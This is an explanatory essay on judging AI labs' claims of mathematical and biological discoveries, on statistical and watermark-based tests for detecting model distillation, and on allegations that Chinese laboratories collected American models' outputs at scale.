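The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. Often it is also unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a benchmark designed to address these complaints. The research organisation Epoch AI released it in September 2026. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August and seemed to him among the most interesting and difficult on his site. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models worked without human help or internet access, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers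 dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. Astra's total rises to five if we count one solution that went over budget and two from a series of less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all of them failed. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computation. A reader who heard only about the five successes would have thought Astra much more likely to solve the next problem.

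Astra is much less likely to have been repeating solutions that Bloom had overlooked, as GPT-5 did, because specialists had studied most of these problems for decades. Its repeated attempts at Problem 126 are further evidence. The problem concerns how many primes divide at least one of the sums formed by adding each pair in a set of $n$ different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the count grows at least as fast as $\log n$, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved this in all four of its attempts, using what Bloom thinks, after a first look, are three distinct arguments. These show that the count grows at least as fast as $n^{1/8}$, $n^{1/3}$ and $n^{1/2}$. A model reciting a memorised proof would probably have given the same one each time.

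Astra's solution to problem 548 shows how a new proof can rest on an old technique. The problem, from 1962, concerns networks of points joined by links. A tree is a connected network with no loops. The conjecture is that a network of $n$ points with more than $\frac{k-2}{2}n$ links must contain every tree of $k$ points. Astra considered all the ways of listing the points in order, and counted how often a later point in the list is linked to the first one. If there are $m$ links, the total over all lists is exactly $2m(n-1)!$. Astra then showed by induction that if some tree of $k$ points is missing, the total is at most $(k-2)\,n!$. Therefore

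$$2m(n-1)! \leq (k-2)\,n! \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \leq \frac{k-2}{2}\,n$$

so a network with more links than this cannot be missing any such tree. Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the first techniques that students of combinatorics learn. Astra certainly learned it from people, but in more than sixty years nobody had found a way to make it work here.

Adamczewski and Bloom are careful about how much originality they claim for the five proofs. They note that a small change to a known method may solve a famous problem, and that experts can need a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. They say mathematicians have yet to digest the proofs, and that for the hardest one, of problem 571, even its relation to earlier work on the problem is unclear.

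By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the later solutions came from a single release by OpenAI, which did not have to keep to the benchmark's budget.

### The 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 sets of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

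OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to a Retraction Watch count cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Some of the revisions corrected citations. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable.

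Less is known about whether the results are original. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, promises better citations in future but mentions no systematic search for earlier work. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers who spoke to The Verge found that other people had already done some of the work, but it does not say how much. Earlier work by other people, the rival explanation that defeated the 2025 claim, therefore applies to some of the manuscripts. It probably does not apply to the most famous problems, because experts would have known of an earlier solution.

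The best-known result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the points where the zeta function equals zero all have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood cases. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. The mathematician Frank Calegari called the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the hypothesis. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, so the proof of a very important theorem can need only a modest new idea.

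It may be too early to judge some other results, because nobody can say how much of a proof is new until someone understands it. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture had made his own work easier, but that he did not know whether anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report from late November, includes his comments and describes the proof as still unverified.

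The same summary covers a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November and said he had obtained with Claude. It cites a newspaper report that researchers have since verified the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the result largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. This is a good reason to share the credit, but human mathematicians' proofs also rely on structures that other people built.

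OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's response that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model to replicate the results. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI released any prompts. Leech and colleagues found prompts for ten of the results, while Engadget reports that the company withheld them.

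It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some very specialised ones, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If the model posed them, it deserves some credit for the questions as well as the answers. But calling those problems "open" would then mean little, since they may have been easy and unsolved only because nobody had asked them before.

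### A finding that somebody else had not published

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed a discovery in biology, where no program can check the result. It said Claude had found a previously unknown system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system pairs a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a repeating pattern of DNA beside the enzyme's gene. This arrangement resembles the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates. The search narrowed these to the 20 most compelling, and one agent noticed the pattern. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published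 the work.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and he said they had shared key findings with it that way. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which carries The New York Times' report, describes Mestre's concern that Anthropic might have trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. It said Claude's main contribution was connecting the repeating pattern with the enzyme. Mestre said his group had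 made that connection more than a year earlier.

If Mestre's records support him, the finding was not new to the world, even if everything in Anthropic's reply is true. Claude could still have made it independently, because the pattern is in the viruses' DNA and two groups searching similar databases could both find it. But Claude could also have benefited from Mestre's work without memorising the whole finding, since a hint that this enzyme was worth looking at might have been enough. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, published in October, says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. The public evidence that it did not is mostly Anthropic's own statement.

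A useful test would be to repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre first mentioned the pattern to Claude. If the older model also found the pattern, Mestre's conversations were not necessary for the discovery. If it failed, that might only be because it was a weaker model.

A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. But according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the company says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Even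 a rumour like that is valuable, because it suggests that current models can solve such a problem and that spending millions of dollars on computation might not be a waste.

### Questions with secret answers

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians began First Proof, a project in which they try to rule out copying before the test begins. The contributors supplied ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already found short proofs but had never published them or posted them online, so a model could not have memorised the proofs from published text or looked them up.

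OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says at least a couple of them had been open for years before their contributors solved them. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct. It had also been confident about another, which turned out to be wrong. Researchers gave the model limited supervision and sometimes prompted it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Because OpenAI ran the test itself, outsiders had to rely on its account of that help.

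Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round, in which the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who had written them. They judged correctness, novelty and the accuracy of citations. The referees gave at least one passing grade for seven of the ten problems.

A success in First Proof is evidence that the model can produce research-level proofs without a published solution to copy, but it is not a discovery in the full sense, because the contributor already knew the answer. In Epoch AI's benchmark, a solution is new to the world as far as anyone knows, but experts must still work out how much of it comes from earlier papers. The secrecy in First Proof could also have failed if a contributor discussed the proof with a chatbot while working on it. In that case, Mestre's worry would apply there too.

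### The record a discovery claim needs

To show that a discovery is the model's own, its developer should provide four kinds of evidence. One is a literature search, by someone who knows the field, for the main steps of the argument as well as the final result. A search for the theorem alone would not have turned up Miller's packing argument. A search cannot prove that no earlier source exists, so the developer should say where it looked and when.

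The developer should also publish the full prompts and everything else the model could draw on, including documents, search tools and hints that a solution exists. If other people were working privately on the same result, the developer must also say whether it trained the model on their conversations. Tracing the influence of particular training documents is difficult, but a developer can at least say when it stopped collecting training data and which kinds of user data it included.

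The number of attempts matters for different reasons in different fields. In mathematics, a valid proof remains valid even after a thousand failures, but the failures help readers judge how often the model is likely to succeed again. OpenAI acknowledged in August that Astra had failed on other major problems but did not say how many, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes. It gave the approximate total in October, and Sutherland wants it to identify the problems the model failed to solve. In biology, the failures help readers judge whether the finding is real. Among thousands of enzymes, some will have odd-looking DNA beside them by chance, so readers need to know how many other patterns the agents flagged and how many of those led to no discovery.

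The last part of the record covers human help, including who chose the problem, who gave hints and who decided which outputs to keep. Picking the one correct proof out of a hundred plausible failures takes mathematical skill, and a person who does it has contributed to the discovery. If the proof checker Lean finds the correct proof, no person has to contribute that skill. Editing matters less. OpenAI's staff edited the manuscript on the zeta function to make it more readable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, but the argument could still have come from the model.

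With such a record and access to the model, outsiders could repeat the attempt and see whether the model finds the result again. They would have to use the original version, because a later one may have been trained on the published solution, and run it without internet access so that it couldn't look the solution up.

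## Can outsiders tell that a model was distilled?

A company that suspects a rival of distilling its model usually cannot see the rival's training records, so it can only examine the rival's model for signs that it was trained on outputs from the company's model. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how often the same signs appear in models that were not trained on those outputs.

### What a positive result is worth

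Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test catches 90% of distilled models and also flags 20% of independent ones. An observer who began by thinking distillation and independence equally likely should respond to a positive result by raising the probability of distillation to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 82\%$$

If the test flags only 1% of independent models, the same calculation gives 99%. A positive result multiplies the odds that a model was distilled by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of distilled models the test flags divided by the share of independent models it flags. This ratio is 4.5 for the first test and 90 for the second. Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching more distilled models. If the first test caught every distilled model but still flagged 20% of independent ones, a positive result would raise the probability to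 only 83%.

How often a flagged model is actually distilled also depends on how common distillation is. If 10 of 100 models are distilled, the first test flags 9 of them and 18 of the 90 independent ones, so two-thirds of the models it flags are independent. The second test flags the same 9 and about one independent model.

### Names and writing style

The weakest evidence of distillation is a model identifying itself as another developer's product, such as ChatGPT. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers may well learn to do this, but a model can also learn it from the web, where people have posted many conversations with ChatGPT. DeepSeek found large numbers of answers by OpenAI's models among its own pretraining pages. If a model identified itself as an obscure assistant more often than as ChatGPT, that would be stronger evidence, because ordinary web text would be a less likely explanation.

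A developer can also easily change the name a model gives for itself. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reproduces the default prompt for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models. Unless the user supplies other instructions, the software inserts a line that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". A developer who had distilled another company's model could add a similar line or delete the teacher's name from the training data. The right name is therefore almost no evidence that a model was developed independently.

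Writing style carries more information, because it appears in every answer. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, training on ChatGPT's conversations made a LLaMA model answer with lists about as often as ChatGPT did. But a model can acquire a style in other ways. An early version of Talkie-1930, the model trained on old books, also started answering with lists after post-training that involved Claude. Style is also easy to remove, since a developer can have another model rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them.

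### Shared mistakes

Two good models will agree on most correct answers whether or not one learned from the other. Agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of distillation, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Scholars use the same principle to work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from others, and Zhang and colleagues named their test after that method.

The test by Zhang and colleagues starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and looks for distinctive mistakes by the source model. The source must choose the same wrong option by a clear margin, even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must usually choose something else. The test then puts the best 40 questions to the suspected model, each in four orders, and counts how often it repeats the source's mistakes. In an illustration with Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its instruction-following version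 made the same choice on 39 of 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues count as unrelated, did so on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. It requires the source model's token probabilities but only text from the suspected model, so an API provider could run it on a competitor's public service.

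However, "related" here means that the models inherited weights from a shared ancestor. The benchmark includes a Mistral model distilled from one of DeepSeek's models. Linking this student to Mistral's base model, where its weights came from, counts as correct, but linking it to its teacher does not. The 87.8% therefore applies to modified copies. A student that started from its developer's own base model might share far fewer of its teacher's mistakes.

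### When similarity comes from common data

Resemblance between two models can also come from training on the same text. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured the size of this effect in *TokenPrint*. They gave 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", to 32 models and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked most likely to come next. The similarity of two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, averaged over the sentences. For example, if two lists of 20 share 10 tokens, they contain 30 different tokens in total, so the similarity is 10/30, or 0.33.

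The main version of the test uses lists taken from a layer near the end of the network, so it requires access to the models' weights. A version that uses only the five most likely output tokens distinguished related models from unrelated ones about as well.

| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | Corrected for shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
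| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes of one model family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known connection | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared all their data but none of their weights resembled each other more than fine-tuned models resembled their own bases. The last column subtracts the overlap that two models show even on different sentences, which comes from common words and similar vocabularies. This correction shrinks the gap between the first two rows from 0.09 to 0.02, and each row contains only three pairs, so the safer conclusion is that shared data can produce about as much resemblance as shared weights. Shared data also produced resemblance across organisations. Models that the chip company Cerebras trained on the same public dataset, with a different vocabulary and recipe, scored 0.35 against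 the originals on a version of the test that uses final outputs, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models.

Two laboratories' models may resemble each other because the laboratories collected the same web pages. Anyone alleging distillation would have to show that the resemblance is greater than shared data can explain, which is difficult when neither laboratory publishes its data.

DeepSeek distilled the fine-tuned models in the table from R1, but the table compares them with the Qwen and Llama models they started from. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1. They measured how often each model's most likely first token matched DeepSeek-V3's.

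| Model | Agreement with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 0.86 |
| InternLM | 0.85 |
| R1 students based on Qwen, 7B and 14B | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.83 |
| R1 student based on Llama, 8B | 0.79 |
| R1 student based on Qwen, 1.5B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.69 |

The known students did not stand out as a group from other models by Chinese laboratories (p = 0.13). An outsider going by the closest match would have accused Qwen3, which is not a documented student of DeepSeek. Distillation did leave a trace in the Llama-based student, which agreed with DeepSeek 10 percentage points more often than Llama 3.1 did. But finding that trace required knowing which model the student started from, and an outsider could not make that comparison for a laboratory that trains its own base models in secret.

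### A test based on the order of the data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to test whether one model is connected to another even when both were trained on the same documents. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model remembers text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspected model also gives higher probabilities to the text that the source model saw late, it must have some connection to that particular training run, because independent training on the same documents would not be expected to produce that pattern.

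The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it visible. For a correlation $\rho$ measured on $n$ pieces of text, the distance from chance in standard deviations is roughly

$$z \approx \rho\sqrt{n}$$

Across a million pieces of text, a correlation of 0.01 is 10 standard deviations from zero and would almost never arise by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. For all but six, a correlation as strong as the one they found had at most about a one in 100 million probability of arising by chance. They also found that one widely used Pythia model was apparently trained on a different version of the dataset than its documentation states.

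The test's false-alarm rate follows from the shuffling, whatever the data contained. But the test requires the order of the source model's training data. Commercial developers do not publish this order, although they could run the test themselves. The test also requires the suspected model's token probabilities, or enough answers to estimate them.

All the descendants in this test inherited the source's weights. A student trained only on the source's text would presumably carry a much fainter trace of the order of the source's training data. Even when Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for the trace directly in text written by the source, one of their methods needed several hundred thousand tokens. The other needed only a few hundred but required retraining part of the source on reshuffled data.

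### More than one ancestor

Most tests consider one possible source at a time, but models can have several. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, developed a procedure that returns a set of ancestors. It compares the suspected model's responses with those of every candidate and checks whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all were equally distant. If so, it adds that candidate to the set and repeats the check on the rest.

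At the usual setting and with enough prompts, the set of models the procedure returns should contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. In trials with two ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The procedure requires only text from all the models.

The guarantee limits how often the procedure misses an ancestor, but not how often it falsely accuses an unrelated model. A procedure that always returned all 50 candidates would also meet it. The small sets suggest that false accusations were rare in these trials, but Qiu and colleagues picked the unrelated candidates at random and did not look for models trained on similar data. They also define an ancestor as a model that was fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise modified to make the suspected model, so a distillation teacher would not count.

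### Marks planted in the teacher's outputs

A provider can make distillation much easier to detect by planting a secret pattern, or watermark, in its model's outputs. In one common design, each time the model writes a token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the model slightly favours tokens on that list. A student model trained on this text picks up a faint preference for green tokens, which the provider can measure with the key.

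An independent model should choose green tokens half the time, whatever its style or training data, because it has no access to the key. If it chooses them at a rate $g > 0.5$ over $n$ different contexts, the probability of a result that extreme by chance is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}$$

With $g$ = 0.52, this is 0.45 for 1,000 contexts and 0.0003 for 10,000.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, improved the design by considering which tokens a student learns from. The older version favours all green tokens equally, even ones that make no sense in context. Theirs uses a small stand-in for the student, since the provider does not know what the real student will be. If the stand-in gives token $t$ a probability $q_t$, and the green tokens a combined probability $L$, then the adjustment is proportional to

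$$q_t(1 - L) \text{ for a green token}, \qquad -q_t L \text{ for any other}$$

If $L$ is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 30% gets a boost of 0.15, and one with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.0005. The mark therefore appears mostly in plausible words, which harm the text less than unlikely ones would.

Xu and colleagues tested this on real distillation. They had a 7-billion-parameter teacher write solutions to school mathematics problems, then trained 3-billion-parameter students on them, 100 on marked solutions and 100 controls on clean ones. In the most realistic setting, with only text from the student and a stand-in from a different model family, they identified 55% of the marked students using the new mark and flagged none of the controls. With the older watermark, they identified 24%. Because there were only 100 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as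 3%.

The control students were a good choice because they had also learned from the teacher. Any resemblance that comes from distillation itself was present in both groups, so the test must have responded to the mark. But this means the test also gave negative results for 100 students that were distilled. It detects only training on marked text, so a provider that adds a mark today cannot use it to investigate models that learned from last year's outputs. Even for recent models, failing to find the mark is weak evidence against distillation. If an observer starts with a 50% probability that a student learned from marked text, a negative result lowers it only to about 31%.

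The mark also made the teacher worse. The teacher solved 67% of the problems at the strength used in this comparison and about 80% at a weaker setting. Paying customers would object, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking only answers to suspicious requests. A student might then learn from a mixture of marked and clean text, and the signal weakens as the marked share falls.

Other marks have smaller drawbacks or can still be detected when marked text makes up less of the student's training data. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to arrange its concluding sentences in particular ways when it answered questions in one field, such as medicine. The mark is in how the ideas relate to each other, so it can survive rewording. They report that a student could be detected when only 5% of its training data came from the marked field.

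Their test asks 100 questions and counts the answers with one of the secret structures. Unmarked models also produce these structures occasionally. From a set of such models, Sun and colleagues estimated that the chance was at most 2.95% per answer, and they set the threshold at

$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{50 \ln 1000} \approx 21.5$$

or 22 answers, to keep the false-alarm rate below one in 1,000. Here the guarantee depends on the suspected model being like the unmarked ones. If its developer had independently taught it to end medical answers in a similar way, it could exceed the threshold honestly. A random key avoids this problem.

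te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the mark in the model's weights, so that it would still work if someone stole them. Their method applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks. They trained a few secretly chosen subnetworks to favour certain tokens. To examine a text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model and checks the tokens that follow the places where those subnetworks were active. The test caught 92.5% of marked text at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the mark lowered benchmark accuracy by only 0.4% on average. After distillation into an ordinary student, the test still caught 79 to 81%.

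Only the planted marks have good results on real distillation.

| Test | Needed from the source | Needed from the suspected model | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Token probabilities | Text | Modified copies |
| Wu and colleagues | Weights or likeliest tokens | Weights or likeliest tokens | Known relatives; a small comparison of students with a relative of their teacher |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Order of training data | Token probabilities, or text to estimate them | Fine-tuned copies |
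| Qiu and colleagues | Text | Text | Modified copies |
| Xu and colleagues | Marked outputs and the key | Text | Distilled students and clean controls |
| Sun and colleagues | Marked outputs and the secret structures | Text | Modified copies and distilled students |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Marked weights and the key | Text | Modified copies and distilled students |

### Why the false-alarm rate is hard to know

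To measure how often a test flags independent models, researchers need models that are certainly independent. These are hard to find for a test based on similarity, because the training data of any model trained on recent web pages probably includes some text by ChatGPT and other popular assistants. Models from before 2022 were not trained on such text, but they differ from current ones in so many ways that a test would rarely flag them as distilled from a modern teacher. A false-alarm rate measured on old models would therefore be too low.

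It is also unclear what should count as a false alarm. A laboratory might never query a competitor's model but still train on web pages where users had posted thousands of that model's answers. A test that flagged the laboratory's model would correctly show that it had learned from the competitor's outputs, but not that the laboratory had collected them deliberately. Marking answers with a secret key does not remove this ambiguity, because an answer keeps its mark when a user posts it online.

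Having several teachers causes similar trouble. Cetin and colleagues' student models learned from a teacher that had trained briefly on DeepSeek-R1 traces. A sensitive test might link such a student to R1 even if the student's developer had never used R1's outputs. Two models may also resemble each other because both learned from a third. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model taught the other.

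Testing a model against many possible teachers also raises the chance of a false match. If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, checking a model against 50 teachers, none of which it was distilled from, has a 39% chance of producing at least one false match.

Combining several weak tests helps less than it seems to when the same data can affect them all. Two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, would together raise a 50% probability to 95%. But if a model calls itself ChatGPT and also writes like ChatGPT, both may come from the same web pages, in which case the second observation adds little to the first. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their test as the sole basis for an accusation, and the same warning applies to a group of tests that the same data could affect.

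### Detecting use without measuring its effect

Even a perfect test would show only that a model had learned from a teacher's outputs. The strength of the trace those outputs leave depends on how much of the teacher's text the student was trained on and how easily it picked up the text's patterns, and neither is much evidence of what abilities the student gained.

Muennighoff and colleagues sharply raised a model's AIME score with only a thousand of Gemini's reasoning traces. If a developer mixed a thousand watermarked traces into a much larger collection of clean text, a watermark test could easily miss them, although they might still have contributed a good deal. Conversely, Gudibande and colleagues' LLaMA model closely resembled its teacher in style but had become worse at factual questions. Finding out what the teacher's outputs contributed would require retraining the model without them,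 which an outsider cannot do without the developer's data.

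## How much do Chinese models owe to American ones?

Some Chinese models learned from American ones, as their developers have said in published papers. American companies and officials go further, accusing China's leading laboratories of secretly collecting the outputs of models such as Claude on an industrial scale. Some of them attribute most of China's recent progress to this. The accused laboratories include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM).

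The public evidence gives good reason to believe that Chinese laboratories obtained outputs from American models and trained on some of them. How much they gained from this is very uncertain, and nobody has shown that they needed those outputs to build comparable models.

### What the laboratories obtained

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that the accusation concerned reasoning traces, which OpenAI hid from its users. DeepSeek later told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

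Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It published more counts in June and September. The June figure below comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, and the September figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

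| Disclosed | Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million (May to July) |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million (May to July) |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
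| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million (June and July) |

The September report also accused Xiaomi, SenseTime and, again, MiniMax, for a total of seven laboratories. That month, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

All the counts come from Anthropic, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. But only Anthropic and the accused can see the traffic, and Anthropic has given some reasons for its attributions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* reports that information attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot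 staff.

The counts also depend on how many accounts Anthropic has linked to a laboratory. The June figure for Alibaba works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day from early June to the end of July to reach the September figure. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it.

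According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to collect training data and also to develop its training infrastructure and research model designs. If so, Alibaba's models owe something to Claude for this engineering and research help, as they do to the company's own programmers.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their customers' requests to Claude and training on the replies. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly did this with nearly 300,000 requests and presented Claude's answers to customers as Kimi's. If so, anyone who used Moonshot's service then to test whether Kimi resembled Claude might have been testing Claude itself.

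In July 2026 the Trump administration alleged that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model using distillation. Moonshot denied it and said that proprietary innovations drove the model, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Such denials only partly settle how much Chinese models owe to American ones, because a laboratory could collect millions of Claude's answers and still believe, perhaps rightly, that its own innovations mattered more.

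Beijing accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and says American firms have done similar things. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne carried in November, reports that when US officials raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments.

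### What they trained on

The clearest evidence that Chinese developers trained on American outputs comes from the developers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for its smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems.

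People rarely invent admissions like these, so they are more reliable than a competitor's accusation. But they mostly concern research projects and small, task-specific models, and the teacher models were often old. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which NDTV carried in July, found military researchers doing the same. One army unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that the unit could process secret code without sending it abroad. None of this shows what went into Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's latest models.

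The evidence about the leading models again comes mostly from Anthropic. Anthropic says that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It can see what Alibaba's accounts asked for, and may be able to infer why, but it cannot see Alibaba's training runs. Its case against MiniMax looks stronger in this respect. Anthropic says it noticed that campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and so could follow the process from data collection to the model's launch.

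An outside test of the finished models would help, but with existing tests it is hard to tell whether one model copied another or both learned from the same web data, unless the teacher's outputs carried a watermark. For now it is reasonable to believe that several leading Chinese laboratories trained on Claude's outputs, mainly because it would be strange to spend money and effort collecting so many for any other purpose. It is much less clear which models they trained on them and at what stage.

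### How much data this was

Lambert tried to convert the February figures into an amount of training data. Moonshot and MiniMax together account for 16.4 million exchanges, and he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each:

$$16.4 \text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 164 \text{ billion}, \qquad 16.4 \text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 410 \text{ billion}$$

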